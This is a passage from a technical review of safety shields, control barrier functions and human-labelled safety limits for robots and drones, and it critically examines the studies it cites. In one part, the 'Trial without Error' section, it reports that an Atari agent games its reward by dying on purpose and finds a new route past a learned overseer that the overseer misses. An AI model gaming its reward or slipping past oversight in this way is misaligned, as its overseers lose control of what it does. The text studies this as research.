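| 4 m | 3 m | 3 m/s |
| 3 m | 2 m | 2 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m | 1 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s |

The robot has to start slowing down at 4 metres. If it follows the limit exactly, it brakes at $\gamma v$, which is 3 metres per second squared at first and less as it gets closer. The brakes can just manage this. With $\gamma=2$ the robot could keep its top speed until it was 2.5 metres away, but would then have to brake at 6 metres per second squared, which is beyond its brakes. So a function can have the right sign in every state and still fail as a barrier if from some states no available action meets the third condition.

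A robot arm needs several barriers. *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025) requires a minimum distance between the arm's links and the operator's head and hand. According to the paper, a lower $\gamma$ favours safety but takes the arm further from its planned path.

A barrier can work perfectly and still permit frightening behaviour. In a simulation in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022), a drone reached 107 kilometres per hour before its barrier forced it to stop, 12 centimetres short of the limit. Someone standing just behind that limit would not be hurt but would probably be terrified. To prevent this, the designer needs to know how close the drone can come and how hard it can brake without frightening that person.

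### A drone tuned to one person's ratings

In *Increasing perceived safety in motion planning for human-drone interaction*, van Waveren, Rudling and colleagues (2023) use a barrier that sets a drone's maximum deceleration and its minimum distance to a person. They update both limits from that person's ratings of how safe the drone seems.

The following barrier, simplified for illustration, has the same two parameters:

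$$h=d-d_{\min}-\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The last term is the drone's stopping distance from speed $v$ at braking rate $a$. Suppose it approaches at 2 metres per second.

| Minimum distance $d_{\min}$ | Maximum deceleration $a$ | Distance at which it must start braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1 m/s² | 3.5 m |
| 2.5 m | 2 m/s² | 3.5 m |
| 1 m | 4 m/s² | 1.5 m |

The drone starts to brake at 3.5 metres with either of the first two settings, but it ends up a metre closer with the first. Someone who dislikes sudden braking might prefer the first setting, and someone who dislikes having a drone nearby might prefer the second. A single personal number, like the exponent in Pandey and colleagues' safety index, could not represent this difference.

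With any of the three settings, the drone cannot touch a person who stands still, provided it can brake at the stated rate. The designer can therefore use the person's ratings to choose among the settings without weakening the guarantee against a collision. *Adapting to Perceived Safety within Human-Drone Interaction* (Rudling, 2022), a master's thesis on the same approach, uses a barrier that guarantees the drone never crashes into the person but leaves the braking and the distance adjustable. The thesis then uses Gaussian processes to learn which flights the person considers safe. These statistical models predict how someone would rate an untried setting from their ratings of similar ones. A later section discusses placing personal limits inside verified ones.

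The barrier constrains a motion planner that computes a flight path, rather than a policy learned by trial and error. Because the designer doesn't have to retrain anything after a rating, the barrier is much quicker to adjust than the two-loop method. But the experiment cannot show how a reinforcement learner would adapt to the limits.

Van Waveren and colleagues tested the drone in a within-subject study of 15 people. They report that adjusting the drone to each person improved its perceived safety. In Rudling's thesis, participants preferred their personalised flight to two general ones. The two works come from the same group and may describe the same participants, so they may not be independent evidence.

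A within-subject design suits such a small group, since it removes differences in how generously people grade. It also makes sense for the people who tuned the drone to judge the result, because a personal setting only has to suit the person who tuned it. It is unclear why they preferred their personal settings. If most of these were gentler than the general ones, people might have liked a gentler general setting just as much. A designer could test this by having people also rate a setting fitted to somebody else.

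*Mapping Safe Zones for Co-located Human-UAV Interaction* (2024) reports that a single drone caused discomfort within 2 metres and could fly safely beyond 3 metres, or beyond 4 metres when there were several drones. These general limits are a reasonable starting point for someone whose preferences are unknown, but they keep the drone unnecessarily far from anyone comfortable with 1.5 metres.

People can also set the numbers themselves. In a handover experiment by Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues (2025), 48 people repeatedly adjusted the approach speed and stopping distance of a robot that handed them objects, some more dangerous than others. This avoids guessing how many centimetres correspond to a rating of "unsafe".

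### Marking states instead of setting numbers

Some limits are hard to reduce to a distance and a braking rate. When a robot serves coffee, the tilt of the cup also matters, and people may accept more tilt when the cup is further away. Yang and colleagues therefore developed SECURE, in which people show the robot which states are safe and a neural network learns the barrier from these examples.

SECURE takes its safe examples from people's demonstrations of the task and assumes that every state in them is safe. Nobody should have to get burned or cut to provide a dangerous example, so people mark near-dangerous states instead. For the coffee robot, they move their own arm around the stationary robot arm to positions that feel too close. SECURE lets them mark even a large distance as too close, including when there is little risk of harm.

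The second condition then changes to require that $h$ be negative in every near-dangerous state. This protects the person if the near-dangerous states completely surround the dangerous ones, because the robot would have to pass through them to do any harm. In practice, people mark a limited number of positions. If someone marks only positions in front of the cup, the network has to extrapolate to those behind it.

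The network, $h_\omega$, learns by minimising the loss

$$L(\omega)=\sum_{s\in S_s}\max(-h_\omega(s),0)+\sum_{s\in S_{nd}}\max(h_\omega(s),0),$$

where $S_s$ is the set of safe examples and $S_{nd}$ the set of near-dangerous ones. An example adds to the loss only if $h$ has the wrong sign. Suppose the network outputs 0.4 and −0.2 for two safe states, and 0.3 and −0.5 for two near-dangerous ones. The second and third outputs are wrong, so the loss is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. (A network that outputs zero everywhere would also have a loss of zero, though it would mark nothing as dangerous. Requiring $h$ to be at least slightly above or below zero would rule this out.)

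In the loss, the labels constrain only the sign of $h$, so people decide where the boundary lies but not how fast the robot may approach it. In the corridor example, $(d-1)^3$ has the same sign as $d-1$ at every distance, so both fit the same labels perfectly. But with $(d-1)^3$, the third condition permits only a third of the speed. The network's design and training determine which of these functions it resembles, and the designer chooses $\alpha$. People in the coffee task judge a stationary robot arm, so their labels contain no information about speed.

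### Choosing among the safe actions

Once the network has learned the barrier, the shield uses it to select actions. It also needs a model of the robot's movement to predict the next state. On each step it does the following:

1. It draws a batch of actions from the policy, which outputs a bell curve over actions instead of a single one.
2. It predicts where each action would lead and keeps those that meet the third condition.
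3. If at most a tenth of the batch is left (the threshold in the experiments), it widens the bell curve and draws again.
4. It averages the remaining actions and carries out the average if that also meets the condition. Otherwise it carries out the remaining action closest to the average.

Averaging the safe actions keeps the robot's behavior close to the policy's, while a safe action picked at random might take it away from its goal. The final check is necessary because the average of safe actions can be unsafe. For example, if a car can safely pass a pillar on either side, averaging the two steering actions drives it into the pillar.

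The redrawing step deals with a policy that strongly favours a dangerous action, such as driving a car forwards into an obstacle, because a batch may then contain no safe action. When that happens, the shield tries actions spread evenly over a range, finds the directions that lead to negative values of $h$, and widens the bell curve along them. The curve widens both ways, so the next batch contains more braking as well as more acceleration, and the check removes the actions that accelerate.

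Yang and colleagues train the barrier first, separately from the policy, and rely on the shield to keep the policy safe. When they trained both together in a driving simulation, the policy had to adapt to a barrier that kept changing, and 77.7% of runs became dangerous, compared with 3.3% under separate training.

### Cars, blocks and a knife

SECURE was tested on three tasks. In the first, a driving simulation, a car had to reach a goal among 16 others moving at random. In the second, a simulated robot arm had to push a top-heavy block to a target without knocking it over. In the third, a real robot arm cut tofu with a knife while a person's arm was sometimes in the way.

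SECURE was compared with two methods of learning from demonstrations, neither of which has a shield. Behaviour cloning copies the action the demonstrator took in each state. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the demonstrations and trains a policy to maximise it. SECURE adds its shield to a policy trained by the second method.

| Task | Measure | Behaviour cloning | Inverse reinforcement learning | SECURE |
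|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Success | 17.9% | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| | Danger | 65.7% | 75.4% | 4.2% |
| Pushing a block | Success | 22.7% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| | Danger | 72.3% | 31.3% | 0% |
| Cutting with a knife | Success | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| | Danger | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The shield greatly reduced danger in the driving task and left the success rate about the same. In nearly half the runs, the car neither reached the goal nor got into danger. In the block-pushing task, the robot also succeeded more often, because a block that falls over cannot reach the target.

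The knife results come from only ten runs per method. The improvement in success over inverse reinforcement learning is a single run, nine instead of eight. Ten runs without touching the arm are a good sign, but they would not be very surprising even if the true rate of contact were 20%. (The chance of ten clean runs would then be about 11%.)

These comparisons show that a shield with safety labels is better than no shield, but not that a learned barrier is better than a simple rule such as "keep the knife 20 centimetres from the arm". The simulations also drew little on people's sense of safety. In the driving task, a program marked a state as near-dangerous when another car was within a fixed distance. In the pushing task, the examples came from an arm steered by keyboard to push too high or too fast.

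### Where the learned barrier falls short

With a true barrier, the robot is safe whichever permitted action it takes. Yang and colleagues' tests show that this isn't true of SECURE. When the shield picked one of the permitted actions at random instead of averaging them, the danger rate in the driving task rose by 18 percentage points. In the pushing task, the robot knocked the block over in 54.2% of runs when they widened the bell curve equally in all directions, and in none when they widened it mainly towards danger. The barrier was meant to check the actions the same way in both versions.

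They attribute the second result to actions that the barrier classifies as safe but that take the robot into states unlike any in its training data, where both the barrier and the policy are unreliable. If so, averaging helps partly by keeping the robot in states like those in the data, and the robot's safety does not come from the third condition alone.

Better labels would not remove the problem entirely. In another test, Yang and colleagues used the known correct barrier for a simple moving robot to label 800 safe and 800 unsafe states without error. They tested the barrier learned from these labels on nine million states. It misclassified 1.9% of the safe states as unsafe, which only makes the robot a little more cautious, but also 4.1% of the unsafe states as safe.

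The loss covers only the first two conditions, so training does not ensure that a robot in a state with positive $h$ has an action that keeps $h$ positive. The shield always found enough permitted actions in the two simulated tasks, but this does not prove that it always will. Yang and colleagues accept that SECURE offers "empirical safety assurances rather than absolute safety guarantees", because demonstrations may contain unsafe behaviour and people cannot always provide near-dangerous examples, for instance in driving.

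### When labels are wrong

People make mistakes when they mark states, so Yang and colleagues flipped some of the labels in the simulated tasks between safe and near-dangerous. They conclude that SECURE performs strongly even when half the labels are wrong, but the detailed results are less encouraging.

| Labels flipped | Driving: success | Driving: danger | Pushing: success | Pushing: danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
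| None | 52.3% | 3.3% | 99.3% | 0% |
| 10% | 44.0% | 8.3% | 77.6% | 17.0% |
| 25% | 48.3% | 4.0% | 32.0% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 42.7% | 5.3% | 64.7% | 3.0% |

In the pushing task, success fell from 99.3% to 32.0% with a quarter of the labels flipped, and to 64.7% with half flipped. With half flipped, the standard deviation between training runs was 42.4 percentage points, close to the largest possible for that average. Some of the trained robots must have nearly always succeeded and others nearly always failed, so a person who relies on one robot could end up with one of the failures.

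The low danger rates are also hard to attribute to the labels. A network with enough data can find the boundary when a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, because most labels near any given state are still right. But if half are wrong at random, the labels contain no information about danger. Yet the car got into danger in only 5.3% of runs, against more than 70% without a shield. Either the flipping left more information in the labels than its description suggests, or something else in the method was preventing the collisions. Oddly, the block also fell more often with 10% of the labels wrong than with 50%. These results are too erratic for a designer to assume that careless labelling is harmless.

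People's real mistakes are unlikely to be random. Someone who misjudges how far a knife can reach will mark all the positions in one area as safe, leaving no correct labels nearby to outweigh the wrong ones.

A shortage of danger labels may be a more practical worry, because demonstrations supply safe states automatically, but people have to mark near-dangerous ones deliberately. In the driving task, the collision rate was only 5.0% with one near-dangerous example for every two safe ones. With one for every four, the barrier classified all the dangerous states in a test set as safe, and the collision rate rose to 73.7%. The same ratio did little harm in the pushing task.

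### Serving coffee with personal and pooled data

Ordinary users defined what was safe in only one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the coffee experiment. Twelve people, ten of them men, first guided the robot arm by hand to show it how to place a cup on a table. The researchers replayed the movements, paused the arm at four points, and asked each person to show which positions of their own arm and which tilts of the cup were safe or unsafe. This gave 2,500 safe and 2,500 near-dangerous states per person and took 45 to 60 minutes.

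In a second session, each participant fetched a book and turned to certain pages while the robot served the coffee. The researchers had trained two policies by behaviour cloning, one on the participant's own demonstrations and one on everybody's, and two barriers, one on personal data and one on pooled data. Each participant experienced all four combinations of policy and barrier three times and rated the robot after every run. The table gives the average ratings, with standard errors for perceived safety in brackets.

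| Policy | Barrier | Task (out of 105) | Safety (out of 42) | Perceived safety (out of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Personal | 73.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 (2.92) |
| Personal | Pooled | 77.1 | 33.3 | 35.4 (2.14) |
| Pooled | Personal | 81.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 (1.83) |
| Pooled | Pooled | 73.6 | 35.3 | 35.8 (2.04) |

The pooled policy with the personal barrier scored highest on all three ratings, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this may show the value of fitting the barrier to the person. But the differences were not statistically significant, and the personal barrier scored higher only with the pooled policy, where it raised perceived safety by 0.6 points. With the personal policy, it lowered perceived safety by 2.2 points. Across both policies, perceived safety averaged 34.8 with the personal barrier and 35.6 with the pooled one. The study therefore gives no real evidence that personal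 barriers make people feel safer.

It is weak evidence against them too, because each pooled barrier had twelve times as much data as a personal one. The comparison therefore mixes up whose data the network used with how much it used. The researchers could have separated the two by also training a pooled barrier on 2,500 states of each kind drawn from all twelve people. Another option would be to start with the pooled barrier and adjust it with a few labels from each person.

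The participants' comments support personal limits more strongly than their ratings do. One person said that a personal barrier matched "exactly how I defined my comfort zone". One participant complained that the robot seemed to aim the cup at their face under the pooled barrier, and another that it avoided them even when they were far away. But these are a few selected remarks, so we can't tell from them how many people felt the same.

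All four versions had a barrier, so the generally high ratings do not show that the barrier made people feel safer. People might have rated a robot without a barrier similarly, particularly if its demonstrated path already stayed away from them.

### What a pooled barrier does with disagreement

When people disagree, minimizing the loss works much like a majority vote. Suppose twelve people label the same range of distances. At 30 centimetres, seven mark the robot as too close and five mark it as safe, so a negative $h$ gives the lower loss and the barrier forbids that distance. At 25 centimetres more people object, and at 35 perhaps only four do, so the boundary ends up near the median of the minimum distances people want. The robot then comes closer than about half of them would like.

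The designer can shift this by giving near-dangerous labels more weight in the loss. If each counts nine times as much as a safe label, the barrier forbids any state that more than a tenth of the people mark as near-dangerous. This has roughly the same effect as the 90% rule would have in the two-loop method. It also makes the robot more cautious with everyone else, which personal barriers avoid.

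Personal barriers need updating, however. *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) argues that a robot's safety limits should change as its user becomes more familiar and proficient with it. A complete update with SECURE could take another hour of labelling. The drone's two parameters would be much easier to revise, perhaps with only a few new ratings.

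### Adjusting how strongly a barrier responds

A quicker way to personalise a barrier is to keep its boundary and adjust only how it responds as the robot gets close. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) does this for a drone that a person steers with a hand-held stylus. The barrier computes the safe command closest to the operator's, and the stylus pushes back with a force proportional to the difference between the two. This warns the operator, but the drone still follows the operator's command, so the barrier does not act as a shield.

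The operator controls the drone's acceleration, which affects the distance only indirectly, so the barrier's third condition takes a different form:

$$\ddot h+k_2\,\dot h+k_1 h\ge 0.$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes, and $\ddot h$ is the rate at which $\dot h$ changes. $k_1$ weights the remaining margin, and $k_2$ weights the speed of approach. Together they determine how early and how strongly the stylus pushes back.

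Few people could choose these two numbers directly, so the operator flies once, watches a replay while feeling the recorded forces, and strengthens or weakens the force at a few moments. A Gaussian process estimates the desired forces for the rest of the flight, returning to the original force where the operator changed nothing. The computer then searches for the $k_1$ and $k_2$ that best reproduce these forces.

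In a simulated flight, one new pair of values for all obstacles reduced the mean squared error between the actual and desired forces by 19.4%, and separate pairs for the two types of obstacle that mattered most reduced it by 23.1%. More than three-quarters of the error remained in both cases, even though Zhang and Tron measured it on the same flight they used for the fitting. They attribute the remaining error to moment-to-moment variation in the operator's adjustments, which a few fixed numbers cannot reproduce.

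They also tried the method on a real drone with three obstacles. The operator asked for a stronger force near one obstacle, a weaker force near another and none near the third, and the stylus responded accordingly. Turning off the force is acceptable when a person is steering and the barrier is only advisory, but in a shield for an autonomous robot, the same preference would remove the protection.

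Similarly, the fitting does not ensure that a robot would stay within the boundary. It keeps $k_1$ and $k_2$ positive and caps them to prevent overly aggressive responses, but if $k_1$ is large and $k_2$ is small, the condition still lets the robot overshoot the boundary and swing back, like a weight on a spring. A designer would have to exclude such combinations before using the fitted values in a real shield, even if the operator liked how they felt.

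## Learning limits from corrections, interventions and safety labels

A kitchen robot can hurt someone with a knife or a hot pan, and one shield parameter could hardly cover both. But people can often recognise danger without being able to define it, as they do when they mark near-dangerous states for SECURE. Researchers have also tried to learn what to forbid by having people take over from the robot, press a stop button, give advice after a failure, or label recordings as safe or unsafe.

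### A blocker that imitates a human overseer

The simplest safeguard is a person who watches every action and blocks the dangerous ones, but nobody can watch the millions of steps that training takes. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, called the Blocker, to take over from the person. For the first four and a half hours, a human overseer saw each action the agent proposed. If the action was catastrophic, the overseer replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The Blocker learned from these records to predict what the overseer would block, then blocked actions itself for the rest of training. It works like a post-shield but doesn't require a formal rule or a model of the environment.

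The Blocker gives each action a score and blocks those above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues set the threshold low, because blocking a harmless action is better than failing to block a catastrophic one. They tested the method on three Atari games, treating certain outcomes as catastrophic.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
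| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong rule is arbitrary, since nothing bad happens at the bottom of the screen in the normal game. This is encouraging for perceived safety, because a blocker can learn a limit with no physical basis if the overseer applies it consistently.

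The researchers also trained agents with penalties for catastrophes but no blocking after the human phase. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because they forgot what they had learned. Once an agent avoids the forbidden zone, it receives no more penalties, and further learning gradually overwrites the earlier lesson. An agent under the Blocker still attempted a catastrophe about once every 80 games. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always choose its top-ranked action.

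In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats the easy first level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran to the top right corner of the screen and waited for the coyote to kill it. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight, probably because the corner looked too different from the Blocker's training examples. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting some of the labels on the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

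A blocker's average accuracy can be misleading, because an agent that gains from an unsafe action the blocker misses will learn to repeat that action. Suppose the corridor robot's blocker recognises people on foot but often misses people in wheelchairs. If passing close saves time, the robot could learn to pass close to wheelchair users in particular.

The other problem is the cost of labelling. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

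$$C=t\times\rho\times N,$$

where $t$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days without a break.

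Labelling therefore takes little human time only while the agent is still dangerous. This is a problem for a real robot, because a careful designer would train it in simulation before letting it near anyone, leaving fewer dangerous actions for the overseer to label. Saunders and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, training an agent in simulation to seek out catastrophes, so that the overseer sees more of them per hour.

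### Danger or lack of progress

Two of the researchers acted as the overseers in these games, so they knew exactly what they were trying to prevent. Other people may take over from a robot for different reasons. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, for about 200,000 steps in all, and estimated the robot's future reward from each state. People mostly took over because the robot was stuck. Its actions just before a takeover were about as good as at other times, but its estimated future reward had usually stopped rising, or had fallen, over the preceding steps.

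A blocker trained on these records would learn to prevent the robot from getting stuck. This could be harmful in the corridor, because a robot that waits for someone to pass is also making no progress. People whose only job is to prevent accidents may behave differently from these participants, who were there to help the robot learn. Still, a takeover looks the same in the data whatever the motive, so a designer who wants safety labels should ask people why they took over, or give them separate controls for "dangerous" and "stuck".

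The same issue affects methods that learn from corrections. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) learns a safety constraint from only the direction in which a person corrects the robot, so people don't have to judge the size of the correction. The method relies on the observation that people's corrections tend to guide the robot towards safer regions, but that may not hold when someone is pushing a stalled robot towards its goal.

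A newer system, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), largely separates the two kinds of help. A learned scheduler decides when a robot arm follows its own policy, returns to a demonstrated path, or runs a programmed routine. A person can still take over for safety. Across five real tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the robot succeeded 89.7% of the time with a human intervention rate of 0.77%. An earlier method that left all corrections to an operator succeeded 83.7% of the time with an intervention rate of 54%. Most of the operator's work had apparently been helping with the task, which a program could do instead. The few remaining interventions should be better evidence of danger, though there may be too few to train a blocker.

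### Working out why a supervisor pressed stop

A good supervisor presses stop before anything bad happens. If someone halts a robot two metres from a staircase, the spot where it stopped is harmless, and a blocker that forbade that spot would have learned the wrong thing. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, address this by modelling the supervisor as someone who looks ahead. The probability of a stop in state $s$ is

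$$P(\text{stop}\mid s,\pi)=1-\exp\Big(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\pi\Big]\Big).$$

Here $c(s_t,a_t)$ is the danger of the action taken $t$ steps from now if the robot follows policy $\pi$. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe the supervisor's caution, and larger values make the stop come earlier. For example, suppose that $\alpha=1$ and the robot is certain to reach a single moment of danger with $c=1$.

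| Steps until the danger | Chance of a stop, $\gamma=0.7$ | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.97$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 5 | 15% | 45% | 58% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 11% | 42% |
| 50 | 0% | 0.5% | 20% |

The robot uses Bayesian inference to estimate $c$ by finding the dangers that best explain both the stops and the runs that nobody stopped. If supervisors halt it on several routes to the staircase, the staircase is the most likely explanation because the routes have it in common. The robot then subtracts the estimated danger from its reward and retrains.

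The formula depends on what the supervisor thinks the robot is about to do. A supervisor who does not know that the robot brakes for stairs will press stop even when it was going to brake in time. The robot cannot observe this belief, so it may conclude that a safe manoeuvre was dangerous. This is partly an advantage for a designer interested in perceived safety, because the stop shows that the approach looked dangerous.

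Poletti and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among five hazards. After 100 rounds of feedback, the robot earned about five times as much reward as the best agent that had received no feedback about the hazards. But a program pressed stop according to the same formula that the method assumes, so the result shows only that the inference works if the formula is right.

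The researchers checked the formula itself with 100 volunteers, who watched nine videos and reported whether and when they would have stopped the robot. These times were compared with the formula's predictions for four videos. In three of them, the volunteers' median time was close to the prediction for at least one of four values of $\gamma$. In the fourth, no value fitted well. This test is lenient because a different $\gamma$ may fit each video, while a robot would need one value chosen in advance. Naming a moment in a recording is also easier than reacting to a moving robot.

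### Repairs from people who are not experts

A supervisor has to keep watching, but in *Correct Me If I'm Wrong*, van Waveren, Pek and colleagues (2022) had a simulated kitchen robot ask for help only after it failed. The robot showed people the kitchen and the actions it had tried, and asked them for a rule to avoid the failure in future. For each of the three tasks, the table gives the share of participants who understood the failure and the share who proposed a rule that would fix it.

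| Task | Failure | Correct rule | Understood | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | No tomato slices left | Fetch a tomato and chop it | 79% | 71% |
| Cake | No wheat flour left | Use almond flour | 71% | 61% |
| Coffee | Robot got stuck on a carpet | Never move onto carpet | 82% | 61% |

Each rule becomes a different kind of shield. The salad shield refines an action by substituting the longer sequence if fetching a slice would fail. The cake shield swaps one item for another when the original is missing. The coffee shield removes any move onto carpet from the list of permitted actions. The robot then retrains with the shield in place.

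With correct rules, the robot relearned the salad task 30% faster than without a shield. It relearned the cake task after 104 episodes on average, while the unshielded robot had not reliably learned it after 500. In the coffee task it needed 24 episodes, and the unshielded robot never learned to avoid the carpet. A penalty for touching the carpet also worked but took 25% more episodes. Faster learning is expected when the shield already contains the correct rules, so the more important question is whether ordinary people can supply them.

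The 28 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and had little or no programming experience. They answered fairly well in plain language, but even those with the right answer struggled to build it from visual programming blocks. Two of the researchers judged which answers were correct. Sorting the answers automatically by shared words put 52 of the 55 correct answers in the right group, but also put 11 of the 29 wrong answers there. Majority voting could remove many of the remaining errors, provided that most people don't make the same mistake.

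One participant's rule for the salad task was to fetch a plate and then a tomato slice, which triggered the same failure again and put the shield into an endless loop. The robot learned to trigger the loop because this ended the episode with a smaller penalty than exploring. In the coffee task, a wrong rule told the robot to go down, right and up whenever it was about to enter the carpet. The robot learned faster and earned more reward with this rule than with the correct one, but only because the detour suited that kitchen. A designer who judged the rules by reward in that kitchen alone would have picked the wrong one. Van Waveren and colleagues suggest testing each rule in a range of scenarios.

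None of these failures is dangerous, but a repair that completes the task can create a danger. Almond flour, for example, saves the cake but could seriously harm a guest with a nut allergy. The method also requests input only after a failure, which is acceptable if the failure is a missing tomato but not if it is a burn. Its shields check only where the next action leads. That is enough for a robot that moves one tile at a time, but a robot with momentum may already be unable to stop in time, like the one that accelerated three cells from an obstacle.

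### From labels on recordings to a cost for each moment

People can also label recordings between rounds of training, when they have time to think. But an "unsafe" label on a two-minute recording doesn't show which moment was unsafe. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* addresses this with a method called RLSF. An evaluator watches a rollout, the program cuts it into segments, and the evaluator marks a segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe moment.

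If $p(s,a)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ is safe, the probability that a whole segment is safe is the product of these values. Products over long segments become tiny. With 500 moments that are each 99% likely to be safe, the product is 0.7%, and training on such numbers is unstable. RLSF instead gives every moment the label of its segment and trains a network to tell the two groups apart. The unsafe moments all get the right label, but many safe moments get the wrong one because something bad happened elsewhere in the segment. With enough data, the network's estimate for a moment approaches the share of its appearances that fall in safe segments:

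$$\hat p=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}}.$$

Here $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the numbers of times the moment appears in segments labeled safe and unsafe. The moment gets a cost of 1 if the estimate is below one half and 0 otherwise. The agent then learns to earn reward while keeping its expected total cost under a limit the designer sets.

The noise can cause the method to mark a safe place as unsafe. Suppose the corridor robot makes 100 runs from its charging station, passes too close to somebody in 60 of them, and gets one label per run. The station appears in 40 safe runs and 60 unsafe ones, so its estimate is 0.4 and the method marks it as unsafe. Shorter segments would fix this, because most segments at the station would contain no close pass, but they require more labels.

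RLSF has a proof that these errors are on the cautious side, meaning that a policy that respects the limit under the learned cost also respects it under the true cost. The proof assumes that the labels are correct and that the data cover every state. A tired evaluator who misses a close pass violates the first assumption. The experiments did not test this, because the labels came from a program that knew the true cost. Excess caution can also persist, because the robot avoids places that the method wrongly marks as unsafe and so collects no new recordings that would correct the mistake.

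To reduce labelling, RLSF shows the evaluator only rollouts with enough new states. It converts each state into a short code by checking which side of several random planes it lies on, so similar states usually share a code. A state counts as new if its code has never appeared in the labelled data. With about 2,000 rollouts to label, this rule worked better than choosing rollouts at random or by the network's uncertainty. But if the codes are coarse, passing someone at 0.8 metres may get the same code as passing at 1 metre, and the evaluator may never see the closer pass.

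RLSF still needs many labels. It needed between about 650 and 4,200 for tasks where one label per rollout was enough. Tasks with small obstacles required a label for every step, and one of these used 7,892 rollouts of 1,000 steps each. At Saunders and colleagues' 0.8 seconds per label, a person would need 73 days of nonstop work to label them all. However, the learned cost function can be reused. One learned with a simple simulated robot also worked for a four-legged one doing the same task.

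### A successor that needs less information

RLSF requires the designer to know how much total cost is acceptable, which makes little sense if nobody can say what the cost is. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) removes this requirement. A person only accepts or rejects a rollout, or the part of it seen so far. A network with a memory then processes the rollout in order and estimates how much each step reduces the chance of acceptance. If four steps have factors of 1, 0.9, 0.3 and 1, the estimated chance is their product, 0.27, and the third step accounts for most of the reduction. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor. A step that is common in both accepted and rejected rollouts tends to keep a factor near 1, so the charging station should add little cost.

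The designer chooses what share of rollouts people should accept, such as 90%. In 12 simulated tasks, the trained agents' average cost stayed below a limit that the method was not given. The method was not robust to moderate labelling noise in every task, although Low and colleagues describe it as robust. For a one-legged hopping robot with a limit of 25, the average cost rose from 18.0 to 33.9 when 5% of the labels were wrong.

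They also ran a small test with a human annotator, who rejected rollouts in which a simulated two-legged runner fell over. After 100 labels per training run, the runner stayed upright in 20 of 30 test rollouts (66.7%), compared with 15 of 30 (50.0%) for RLSF. Falling over is easy to see and is mainly a failure of the task, so the test provides little evidence of how the method would perform when people disagree about what feels dangerous.

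Other recent work, such as *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), tries to learn safety limits from people's choices between rollouts. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats these choices as reflecting an unknown mixture of aims, and drops the assumption that people judge safety separately from the task. This approach is more realistic, given why people took over in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study.

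### Blocking an action or making it costly

The Blocker and the kitchen shields change the robot's actions immediately, while Stop-feedback, RLSF and TraCeS give dangerous actions a cost, which affects only what the robot learns to do. Under a limit on average cost, a robot allowed an average of one close pass a day could make none for a month and then 30 in an afternoon. Low and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent violations during training, and they suggest adding safety filters. A cost may be enough for behaviour that is unpleasant but harmless, such as overtaking people abruptly, but anything irreversible needs to be blocked.

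Blocking actions need not make the robot worse at its job. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a filter can still reach the best policy that safety allows, provided the filter prevents every violation and restricts the agent as little as possible. The Road Runner Blocker failed the first condition, and a low blocking threshold makes the second harder to meet, so the result gives little assurance about blockers learned from people.

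Designers can also use both. *CBF-RL* (2025) filters a humanoid robot's actions during training and also rewards safe behaviour, so that the finished policy remains safe without the filter. Saunders and colleagues' Pong agent stopped attempting catastrophes once it no longer learned or took random actions, which suggests that a fixed policy may not need its blocker in situations it has already mastered. A robot that keeps learning among people could forget what it has mastered, so it should keep its blocker.

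## How people respond to a shielded robot

A robot that keeps its blocker will still stop, slow down and turn aside, and the people around it will see these movements but not the reasons for them. When the corridor robot halts three metres from somebody, that person can't tell whether it has detected them, is letting them pass or has broken down. They may not think of the real reason, which might be that the shield's model allows for them suddenly walking into the robot's path.

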